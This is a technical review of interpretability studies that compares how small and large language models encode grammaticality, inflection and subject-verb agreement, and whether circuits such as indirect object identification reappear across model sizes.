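Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so the direction might only separate probable sentences from improbable ones. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of their material and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Nearly all the previously successful probes succeeded again, except in the smallest models.

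They ran similar checks for plausibility, truth and other properties that can make a sentence seem better or worse. Probes fitted on grammar succeeded on 11.2 percent of the datasets for these properties, compared with 55.9 percent of grammar datasets. Removing the part of $\theta$ that these properties share changed the results little, though results for smaller models again worsened the most.

The weak signal in the smallest models may therefore partly reflect something other than grammar, in which case the success rates understate the real effect of size. Alternatively, the signal may just be so close to the cutoff that any disturbance turns a success into a failure.

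### Nine Pythia models and sixteen others

The shares of 51.5 and 59.0 percent pool all five families. This mixes comparisons between small and large Pythia models, which share a training recipe, with comparisons between Pythia and other families, which differ in training text and vocabulary as well. A regression could separate the two by giving each family its own baseline:

$$\text{success} = a_{\text{family}} + b \log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

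Here $b$ depends only on differences within families. The pooled shares don't isolate the effect of size, and they probably overstate it. All six models with fewer than 600 million parameters come from Pythia or GPT-2, the two families with the least training text. Li and Subramani list about 8 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 300 billion for Pythia, against 4 trillion for OLMo 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. Some of the variance that Li and Kim attribute to size may therefore be due to the amount of training text.

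Within Pythia, size clearly matters at the low end, where the probe succeeded on 9 datasets in the smallest model and on at least 27 in every larger one. Among the largest models, the model family seems to matter more than size. For a later experiment on other languages, Li and Kim picked the five models with the strongest signals, which were Llama, Qwen3 and OLMo models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, had weaker signals than a Llama model a quarter of its size. The largest OLMo and Qwen3 models weren't among the five either, although the largest Qwen3 model had the highest success rate in the first experiment.

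*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from comparing models within the same family above 1 billion parameters. The researchers took 50,000 English sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. They then tested the probe on existing grammaticality benchmarks, six of them in other languages. The table gives the probability that the probe scores a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5.

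| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The probe did better on the larger model in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.04 for Llama and 0.08 for Gemma. When the models' own probabilities were used instead of the probe, the gains were 0.03 and 0.01. At least for Gemma, the larger model's advantage is much clearer inside the model than in its behaviour.

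This advantage may not be about grammar alone. A probe trained on English works better in Swedish if the model represents the two languages similarly, and larger models may represent them more similarly. Two sizes per family are also too few to show the shape of a trend.

### The last layer and longer vectors

Li and Kim always used the last layer, which is probably not the best place to look. Wang and colleagues tried every layer and found that the middle ones generally worked best. Graichen and colleagues could identify the best location in 56 studies, and it was most often the middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues, who probed for links between words, found the best layer in the first half of the network for most models. A causal model uses its last layer to predict the next token. After a full stop, that token is usually the start of another sentence, and whether the finished sentence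 was grammatical may not matter much for predicting it.

Probing the last layer would distort the comparison if small and large models lose different amounts of information about grammaticality before that layer. A small model might overwrite this information because its vectors are smaller, in which case probing each model's best layer would narrow the gap between sizes. But a large model has more layers after the middle in which to discard it, which would widen the gap at the best layer. Wang and colleagues used the best layer for each model and still found an advantage for larger models, so the use of the last layer probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

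Longer vectors are harder to rule out. Pythia's vectors grow from 512 numbers in the model with 70 million parameters to 5,120 in the one with 12 billion. A mass-mean probe can't easily use the extra numbers to memorise labels, but it can benefit from them in another way. Suppose that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differ on average by the same small amount $\delta$ in each of $d$ numbers, and that each number also varies independently at random with standard deviation $s$. With enough sentences to estimate the averages well, the probe's expected accuracy is

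$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{d}}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta/s$ is 0.02, accuracy is 59 percent with 512 numbers and 76 percent with 5,120. The larger model's individual numbers are no more informative in this example. There are just more of them, so more of the random variation averages out.

The effect is smaller in real vectors because their numbers are not independent. But Wang and colleagues found that even probes on small random subsets of a model's numbers detected some of the signal, so the signal seems to be spread widely enough for longer vectors to help.

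A larger model's longer vectors may really make grammaticality easier to decode, but that doesn't show that the model represents it better. One way to control for length would be to fit the probe on the same number of randomly chosen vector entries from each model. Agarwal and colleagues partly controlled for length, since two of their three probes compressed every vector to 256 numbers, but longer vectors still gave those probes more weights to fit.

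### Plural and past tense at every size

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a single word's inflection and identity (its dictionary form) from its vector. For "walked", the correct answers are past tense and "walk". They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each layer, and used random labels to measure selectivity. The study covers masked models such as BERT, causal models such as Llama 3.1, and English and five other languages.

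In English, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection was roughly 90 to 98 percent throughout the network in every model. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families. Values are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | Inflection, middle | Selectivity for inflection, middle | Inflection, last layer | Word identity, last layer |
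|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 110M | 97.7 | 55.6 | 95.1 | 50.7 |
| BERT Large | 340M | 97.8 | 52.0 | 94.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 97.1 | 54.1 | 90.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 97.3 | 54.9 | 91.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 95.9 | 58.9 | 93.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 96.6 | 53.8 | 95.8 | 78.1 |

In the middle of the network, the probe's accuracy on inflection differed by less than a point between smaller and larger models in each of these families. In the last layer of Qwen2.5, the probe was only 2.8 points more accurate on the larger model, but that meant 40 percent fewer errors.

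Word identity became harder to recover in the deeper layers of every model, with the score falling from 85.8 to 50.7 percent in BERT Base, but the larger models in the table retained more of it. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflection because it constrains the form of the text, and lose the exact word as their vectors take in more context. They acknowledge that word identity has far more possible answers than inflection, which makes it harder to predict and could explain part of the contrast.

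Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 40 and 60 points after the first layers, but it is hard to compare across model sizes. A probe can learn the random labels only if it can identify the word. Where a model's layers hold less information about word identity, accuracy on the random labels falls and selectivity rises, even if inflection is no easier to decode.

At the start of the network, where words are still easy to recognise, selectivity can be very low. In Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, the linear probe scored 94.2 percent on inflection there and 92.5 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of 1.7 points. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have less than a fifth as many dimensions, the probe scored only 59.2 percent on the random labels. The lower selectivity of the larger BERT and Qwen2.5 models in the table is therefore weak evidence that they encode inflection less well.

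The German results show that other factors can outweigh size. In the last layer, accuracy on inflection was 91.1 percent for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 93.5 percent for the larger. A model with only 124 million parameters, trained on about a gigabyte of German text, reached 95.2 percent. Its vocabulary is probably part of the reason, because its accuracy was already 91.1 percent at the start of the network, compared with 74.4 percent for both Qwen2.5 models.

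Li and Subramani also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what they encode. They built these vectors from the average activations for each inflection, for example to move "jumped" towards the "-ing" form. In most models, this changed the probe's answer 98 to 100 percent of the time at all depths. They checked only the probe's answer, not the words the model would then produce. A linear probe responds by construction to movement along its own directions, so the result confirms that simple directions separate the inflections but doesn't show whether the models use them.

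The models differ greatly in how they compress their vectors, and this has more to do with family than with size. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, nearly all the variation in the middle layers lies along a few directions because some activations become extremely large. The largest activation is about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. BERT, Gemma 2, Llama and OLMo 2 compress their vectors more gradually.

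The probes still detected inflection in the compressed layers. Li and Subramani's abstract links this compression to weaker steering, but their detailed results show only one clear drop, in DeBERTa, a masked model that compresses gradually. Compression may matter more for a mass-mean probe, which doesn't reduce the weight of activation values that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so moving Li and Kim's probe to the middle layers might help in some model families and hurt in others.

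### Why the two studies disagree

Six models appear in both studies, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. The grammatical property each study tested probably matters most. The form of "keys" shows that it is plural, and probes could read inflection in English with about 90 percent accuracy or more at the start of the network. Later layers could add only a few percentage points, which leaves little for a larger model to improve. A full stop doesn't show whether the sentence before it was grammatical. The model has to compare "keys" with "are" and carry the result to the end of the sentence, although it isn't directly trained to do this.

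Differences between the probes add to the contrast. Li and Subramani trained theirs on the same kind of text that they tested them on, so each probe could adapt to its model. Li and Kim's probe used only the difference between two averages, and in their first experiment they built it from linguists' examples and tested it on BLiMP's templated sentences. Nearly every model scores close to the maximum when the task is easy and the probe is flexible, but scores vary more with a hard task and a rigid probe. Li and Kim's smallest model also has only 14 million parameters, about an eighth as many as BERT Base, and it produced their lowest success rates.

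*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) offers separate evidence that difficulty matters. It found that the accuracy of probes for links between words depended most on how far apart the words were and how deeply the link was embedded in the sentence. Model size may have no single effect on decodability, because the measured effect can be large or small depending on how hard a property researchers choose.

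A more informative comparison would look for the subject's grammatical number at a word that doesn't show it. In the cabinet sentence, that word is the singular noun "cabinet", where a causal model needs the information that the subject is plural. Researchers could probe for it there in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, using the same kind of probe and the same number of vector entries. The property would be as simple as in Li and Subramani's study, but the model would have to relate words to one another, as in Li and Kim's.

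## Do small and large models use the same features for subject-verb agreement?

Intervention experiments so far suggest that models of different sizes handle subject-verb agreement in the same broad steps. The vector for the subject noun marks it as plural, attention heads carry this information to the place where the model predicts the verb, and later components turn it into a preference for "are" over "is". Researchers have found some of these steps in models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and the most complete account comes from the smallest model. There is little evidence for the claim that the mechanism gets simpler as models grow.

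### From many neurons to one direction

Finlayson and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and set a single neuron (here, one entry of a layer's vector) to the value it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or vice versa. They then measured how much this shifted the odds towards the wrong verb form.

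In models of every size, the neurons' effects kept growing towards the last layers when the subject came directly before the verb. If even one adverb separated the two, the effects peaked at the very start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The larger models had the same two patterns, but their most important neurons had smaller effects, and the peaks extended over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is similar across sizes but more distributed in larger models. Some of this difference may arise simply because a layer of the largest model has 1,600 neurons, compared with 768 in the smallest, so if a signal covers the whole vector, each neuron carries less of it.

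Larger models also didn't have a consistently stronger preference for the correct verb. When adverbs separated the subject and verb, the two smallest models had the strongest preference. But this measure averages probability ratios, so a few sentences where a model is extremely confident can dominate the average.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a more compact description in Google's Gemma 2B. They patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, where a relative clause separated the subject from the verb. One attention head in layer 13 had by far the largest effect at the last position. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction, and much of the same layer's MLP response to that direction came from one neuron. The neuron's activation was positive for plural subjects, which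 made "are" and "were" more likely, and negative for singular subjects, which made "is" and "has" more likely. Moving the head's output along this direction was enough to reverse the model's choice of verb, even in Spanish sentences.

They then looked for the same thing in Gemma 7B and in Gemma 2 2B, a newer model. Each had one head that seemed to play this role, in layer 22 of 28 in Gemma 7B and layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. In all three models, including the original 18-layer one, the head is about four-fifths of the way through the network. This is good evidence that the algorithm extends from 2 to 7 billion parameters within one family, and that a head's relative depth can carry over even though its layer number doesn't. However, the evidence covers only one developer's models and only a late stage of the process. It doesn't show how the head finds the subject or how the models represent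 the subject's number before that information reaches the head.

### Plural nouns and a default singular verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced grammatical number from the noun to the verb in Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the model's attention layers and MLPs, its word embeddings, and its output vectors for words. They then searched the autoencoders for features that differ between singular and plural sentences and that change the verb when altered.

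A feature has to pass both tests because an intervention can produce an effect that the model never uses. One feature in the fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers forced it on at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". Normally, its value there depended on "woman", so the model could not have been using it to make a verb agree with "dogs".

Their sentences come in matched pairs, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", which both stop where a verb could follow. For each of 367 verbs, the researchers compare the probabilities of the two forms, for example

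$$\ln \frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})}$$

They combine the results into one score, $B$, which gives less weight to verbs that are unlikely in that sentence. The higher $B$ is, the more the model favours singular verbs. If they tested only one verb, a feature that favours "has" because the word signals a past event could be mistaken for a number feature.

Now take a feature that is strong on "dogs" and weak on "dog". The researchers run both phrases and record the scores $B_s$ (singular) and $B_p$ (plural). They then run the plural phrase again with this feature set to the value it had on "dog", and call the new score $B_{p \to s}$. The feature's strength in this direction is the share of the original difference that the swap accounts for:

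$$\text{strength}_s = \frac{B_{p \to s} - B_p}{B_s - B_p}$$

The opposite swap gives "dog" the value from "dogs":

$$\text{strength}_p = \frac{B_{s \to p} - B_s}{B_p - B_s}$$

A strength of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it did as much as replacing the noun. It is easier to make Pythia treat a plural as a singular than the reverse. For the strongest plural feature in its embeddings, the average strength over phrases of this type is 0.63 when the feature is weakened on plural nouns and 0.26 when it is strengthened on singular nouns. For example, suppose that $B$ is 1 for "The dog in the park" and −1 for "The dogs in the park". Weakening the feature on "dogs" raises the score from −1 to 0.26, which makes singular verbs more likely than plural ones. Strengthening it on "dog" lowers the score from 1 to 0.48, so singular verbs are still more likely.

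Nearly all the noun features the search found responded strongly to plurals and weakly to singulars. Noun features that responded strongly to singulars turned up only with an additional set of longer sentences. Near the network's output, the most important feature makes singular verbs more likely. It is active by default, and plural nouns suppress it. Features that promote plural verbs matter less. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that plural is the marked value in Pythia-70M, meaning that the model represents it explicitly, while singular is the default.

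In "The dogs in the park", plural information reaches the last word by two routes. In the direct route, attention carries it from "dogs" to "park", where it suppresses the singular-verb feature and promotes plural verbs. The other route has two steps and goes through "in", the word right after the subject. One feature at "in" is active after singular nouns and suppresses a plural-verb feature at "park". A plural noun suppresses the feature at "in", so the plural-verb feature is no longer suppressed. A second feature at "in" responds to plural nouns and promotes the same plural-verb feature directly. The researchers found no routes with three or more steps. When the subject is the last word, as in "The man that the dog", the model doesn't need attention to move the subject's number to another word. This fits the contrast in GPT-2 between verbs that directly follow their subjects and verbs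 that don't.

The two-step route also explains a mistake the model makes inside relative clauses. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but the route copies the plural signal from "lawyers" onto every word of the relative clause. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural-verb feature from "minister", the model's preference for a singular verb increased. The route carries plurals more effectively than singulars, which is probably why "The lawyer that the ministers" leads to fewer mistakes.

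Their account explains what the model copies and where the copy goes, but not how the model picks the right noun, which is the step that requires the most grammar. For the plural signal to travel from "dogs" to "park", an attention head at "park" has to give a high weight to "dogs" and not to some other noun. The researchers trained dictionaries on the vectors that determine these weights, hoping to find a feature for "subject of the verb". In one important head, 11.0 percent of the dictionary features weakened the connection by more than half when removed individually, compared with 11.6 percent of random directions, so the dictionary did not help.

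### What replicated in Gemma and Llama

To test whether the finding holds in larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained dictionaries on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested every feature and kept those with a strength above 0.2 in at least one direction. The table gives the number of features they kept, both strengths of the most important one, and the sum of the plural-to-singular strengths across all of them.

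| Sentence type | Model | Important features | Top feature, plural to singular | Top feature, singular to plural | Sum, plural to singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog in the park" | Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 3.53 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| "The dog that the woman sees" | Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 3.60 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
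| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| "The man that the dog" | Pythia-70M | 7 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 3.70 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.74 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.53 |

Only one feature in the table, in Llama, is stronger on singular nouns. So plural is the marked value in all three dictionaries. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a sign that the models represent grammatical number similarly.

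The lack of singular features is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary could give the same result for a model that treats singular and plural symmetrically. Suppose a model represents "dog" as $n - v$ and "dogs" as $n + v$, so that number shifts the noun's vector equally far in opposite directions. If we write $n'$ for $n - v$, the same two vectors are $n'$ and $n' + 2v$, and only the plural has anything added to it. A dictionary can use only a few features for each vector, and their strengths are rarely negative, so it is more likely to learn the second description, which needs one feature for number instead of two. The lack of singular features may therefore be due to the dictionary as much as to the model.

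The difference between the effects of adding and removing the plural feature is better evidence for a default singular, since it comes from the models' behaviour. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the feature has a much larger effect than adding it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar imbalance in the same Gemma model, using a different method much later in the network. Their steering completely reversed the model's verb preference after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. In Llama, however, adding the main plural feature has the larger effect on all three sentence types. The default singular is fairly well supported in Pythia and Gemma but doubtful in Llama, the largest of the three models.

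Finlayson and colleagues came to the opposite view about verbs. GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, and they suggest the plural verb may be the default. In English, the singular verb takes the ending ("confuses"). The two findings may be compatible. If a model tends towards the plain form "confuse", something must push it towards "confuses" after a singular subject, and a singular-verb feature that stays on until a plural noun suppresses it would do this.

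### Does the mechanism get simpler with scale?

On sentences like "The dog that the woman sees", the number of important features falls from 8 in Pythia to 3 in Gemma and 2 in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a "simplification-with-scale finding" and hope that their method will therefore work well on even larger models. On the other two sentence types, Llama has one more important feature than Gemma. The counts for Pythia, Gemma and Llama are 8, 1 and 2 on one type and 7, 2 and 3 on the other. The table therefore shows a difference between one very small model and two larger ones.

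Even this difference may not be about simplicity. The strengths of Pythia's eight features add up to about 3.6, so if their effects were independent, swapping all eight would change the verb preference more than three times as much as replacing the noun does. The features must therefore overlap a great deal, and can't be eight separate parts of a mechanism. They differ in meaning, with one strongest on words for people, such as "farmers" and "voters", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, religion and communication. But they probably share a plural direction, which the dictionary has divided among them. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their dictionaries split single features elsewhere in Pythia too.

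How finely a dictionary splits features depends partly on its size. Pythia's embedding dictionary has 8,192 entries, or 16 for each dimension of the model's vectors. Gemma's has 16,384 and Llama's 32,768, or about 7 and 8 per dimension. Finer splitting could therefore explain why Pythia has more plural features. Relative to vocabulary, however, Llama's dictionary is the largest, with one entry for every 4 tokens, compared with one for every 6 in Pythia and one for every 16 in Gemma. It isn't clear which ratio matters more, so dictionary size is only a possible explanation.

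Another possibility is that the larger models have fewer important features because they spread grammatical number across more features, each with a weaker effect. On "The dog in the park", the important features have a combined strength of only about 0.5 in both Gemma and Llama, and the rest of the effect may come from many features that each fall below the cutoff of 0.2. That would be closer to what Finlayson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 than to simplification. A direct test would be to take the average difference between plural and singular nouns in each model, swap only that direction, and measure how much of the effect it accounts for. If one direction were enough in Pythia too, the larger models could not represent number much more simply than Pythia does.

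The replication also covers only the first step of the mechanism. Embeddings are the model's input, so swapping the plural part of an embedding is close to swapping the word. Any model that handles agreement correctly should respond to this, whatever it does afterwards. The result shows how the larger models mark plural on nouns and that this marking affects the verb. For both Gemma and Llama, it is unknown whether plural nouns then suppress a default singular-verb feature, and whether there is a two-step route through the next word.

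Finding out would take a lot of computation. In Pythia, the researchers used gradients to pick out promising features before running the full swaps. In the two larger models, this shortcut missed important features, even in the embeddings. This doesn't affect the counts in the table, which come from an exhaustive search in all three models. But with a dictionary of the same size for every attention and MLP output, Llama would have about two million features to test, not counting the connections between them. Even if the mechanism is simpler in a larger model, it could be much harder to find.

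The three models come from different developers, so they differ in vocabulary and training text as well as size. Embedding dictionaries for the larger Pythia models would have been a much better test of the effect of size.

### Do other kinds of agreement use the same components?

If a model handles different kinds of agreement with the same mechanism, a finding about subjects and verbs might also apply to "these dogs" or "the girl saw herself". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP dataset, they selected the 1 percent of units (single entries in the vectors after each layer) whose activation magnitudes differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

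Two datasets on subject-verb agreement shared 40 percent of their selected units on average. The overlap between different kinds of agreement was 15 to 23 percent, compared with 6 to 8 percent between agreement and other grammar. The overlap expected by chance was 1 percent. So different kinds of agreement share some units, but most of the units selected for one kind are not selected for another.

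Some of the shared units may simply respond when a word doesn't fit its context. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words that made less sense but broke no grammatical rule. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, nearly as much as different kinds of agreement overlap with one another and more than agreement overlaps with other grammar.

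They also set the selected units to zero and measured how much BLiMP accuracy fell on sentences not used to select the units. The table gives the average over all the datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2B | 3.9 |
| Falcon 3 | 3.2B | 5.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3B | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9B | 0.8 |
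| Mistral | 7.2B | 12.7 |

Removing random units lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The two largest models, Mistral and DeepSeek, are almost the same size, but Mistral has the second-largest effect in the table and DeepSeek the smallest. Comparing GPT-2 XL only with Mistral would therefore suggest that the effect increases with size, while comparing it only with DeepSeek would suggest a decrease. In DeepSeek, units selected in this way seem to contribute little to grammatical judgements, perhaps because other units can perform the same function.

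Results are more orderly within model families, though they don't always show a trend with size. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, located the attention heads that matter for verb agreement in many languages. They then checked whether the overlap between languages depends on model size, using five sizes of BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. The overlap rose with size in some families and hardly changed in others. The study compares languages within each model, so it doesn't show whether a particular head in a small model has a counterpart in a larger one.

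*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) comes closer to answering that, but for a different piece of grammar. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so "her" can't follow the verb. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object after it, as in "The man knows that the teacher liked her". Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty object position a filler-gap dependency. Kumon and Yanaka patched activations between such pairs of sentences in seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. In the 16-layer Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads in the middle layers stood out across constructions. By contrast, they found no common mechanism for the contexts that allow "any" and "ever".

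When the filler-gap experiment was repeated in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B, each model had a localised mechanism that the constructions shared, but it was in earlier layers in models with more layers. The two Pythia models, which both have 32 layers, gave similar results even though the larger one has much longer vectors. They also share their training text, so this is fairly good evidence that the number of layers affects the mechanism's location more than the number of parameters does. The stable relative depth of the agreement head in Gemma may therefore not hold for other grammatical phenomena or other model families.

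The three heads in Pythia 1B also seem to help with agreement. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the heads' outputs, accuracy on BLiMP's subject-verb datasets improved only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, as in the cabinet sentence. The heads may therefore handle relations between distant words more generally, including the step that Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain in Pythia-70M. Kumon and Yanaka ran this test only on the 1B model, so it isn't known whether the corresponding heads in larger Pythia models also help with agreement.

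## Do circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones?

The agreement studies compared single steps of a mechanism, such as one attention head in three Gemma models. A stricter test is to look for a small model's whole circuit in larger models. Within a model family, the same kinds of heads usually reappear and work in the same order, but the particular heads and their number change. The evidence across families is mixed. Above about 10 billion parameters, most of the work shows that researchers can still run their methods, but doesn't show that the findings from small models still hold.

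The strongest case that circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training, and measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Subject-verb agreement was one of their four tasks.

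### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues treated each model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node. For subject-verb agreement, they ran each model on a normal input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". An edge matters if replacing its value with the one from the corrupted input makes the model do worse.

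With so many checkpoints to cover, they used gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, in a number of runs that doesn't grow with the size of the model. They then kept the edges with the largest scores and gave all the others their values from the corrupted input. The circuit is the smallest set of edges for which

$$\frac{M(\text{circuit})}{M(\text{full model})} \geq 0.8$$

For agreement, $M$ is the total probability of verbs that match the subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't. If this difference is 0.50 in the full model, the circuit alone must reach 0.40. The search stopped at 5 percent of the model's edges, so most of the model was running on the wrong sentence during this test.

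The threshold makes the circuits reasonably faithful, but up to a fifth of the performance can come from outside them. It also doesn't show that the circuits are complete, and Tigges and colleagues say there is no definitive test for that.

### How a model finds "Mary"

The best-understood circuit in language models is the one for indirect object identification. Researchers first described it in 2022, in the smallest version of GPT-2. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version of the prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

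In Pythia, the circuit has three steps:

1. **Noticing the repetition.** Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time, also help to signal that the name has occurred before.
2. **Steering away from the repeated name.** S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to tell later heads which name, and which position, to avoid.
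3. **Choosing the other name.** Name-mover heads attend from the last word, "to", to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Copy-suppression heads separately lower the probability of "John".

The indirect object identification task requires little grammar, despite its name. The model doesn't have to represent the correct name as an indirect object, because it can get the answer by finding the two names and rejecting the one that occurs twice. Findings about the circuit for this task are therefore mainly about how models copy names.

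### What carried over within Pythia

Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the model with 160 million parameters and then checked whether larger models used the same steps. For each step, they calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of removing the expected kind of head}}{\text{effect of removing every head that could affect this step}}$$

The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed fairly constant through training once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

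The timing was similar across model sizes too. Induction heads appeared soon after the models had read 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, at about the time the models learned the task. Larger models didn't always learn the task faster. Those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned it about as slowly as the one with 160 million, while those in between learned it faster. The Pythia models share the same training text, which makes the comparison between sizes cleaner, but the timing may depend on that text.

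However, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads helped all these Pythia models by lowering the probability of the wrong name, but in the original GPT-2 circuit they lowered the probability of the right one.

Heads changed roles even within a single model. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, with no matching fall in performance. Since even one model may not keep its heads in the same roles, it would be unreasonable to expect a larger model to have an exact counterpart of each head. It is better to compare the kind of head and its place in the sequence.

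The shares are good evidence that the larger models contain the known algorithm, but weaker evidence that they contain no other mechanism. A share of 50 percent means that half of the effect came from heads the tests didn't identify. The tests were also lenient. A head could count as a name-mover if it passed a copying test on more than 10 percent of names and removing it hurt performance. A larger model could pass these checks and still have an additional mechanism that the small one lacks.

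### What this says about agreement

Tigges and colleagues traced the order of a circuit's steps across model sizes only for the indirect object task. For subject-verb agreement, they found circuits, measured their size and stability, and confirmed that most of the computation happens in MLPs. They didn't check whether, in a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", a 2.8-billion-parameter model moves the information that "keys" is plural to "cabinet" by the same route as a small model.

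The emphasis on MLPs is compatible with the single late heads in Gemma, because one or two heads may be enough to carry the subject's number while many MLPs turn it into a preference for particular verbs.

By the end of training, all but the smallest model performed similarly on agreement, as they did on the other tasks. This makes their circuits easier to compare, because differences between them can't simply reflect differences in performance. It also means the task was too easy to reveal any mechanism that larger models might use for harder sentences.

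Circuits tended to be larger in larger models. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was 0.72 for both agreement and indirect objects, 0.9 for comparing years and 0.6 for choosing pronouns. These figures are imprecise because they come from at most six models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role in a larger model, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

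A larger model also has more nodes that could be part of a circuit. The smallest Pythia model has 54 nodes (attention heads and MLPs), and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,056. A circuit could have ten times as many nodes in the larger model and still be a smaller fraction of it. Whether the larger circuit is a more complicated mechanism depends on whether its extra heads do anything new.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives a different picture for induction heads, which it counted in five models:

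| Model | Induction heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 3–6 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 4 | 256 |

The number of induction heads doesn't rise with parameter count. The smaller Pythia model has more of them, and it also has three times as many heads in total. However, this count includes only heads with a particular attention pattern, whereas the circuits of Tigges and colleagues include everything needed to reach 80 percent of performance. The count also depends heavily on how induction heads are defined. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used another criterion and found 25 heads with an induction pattern in Pythia 1.4B.

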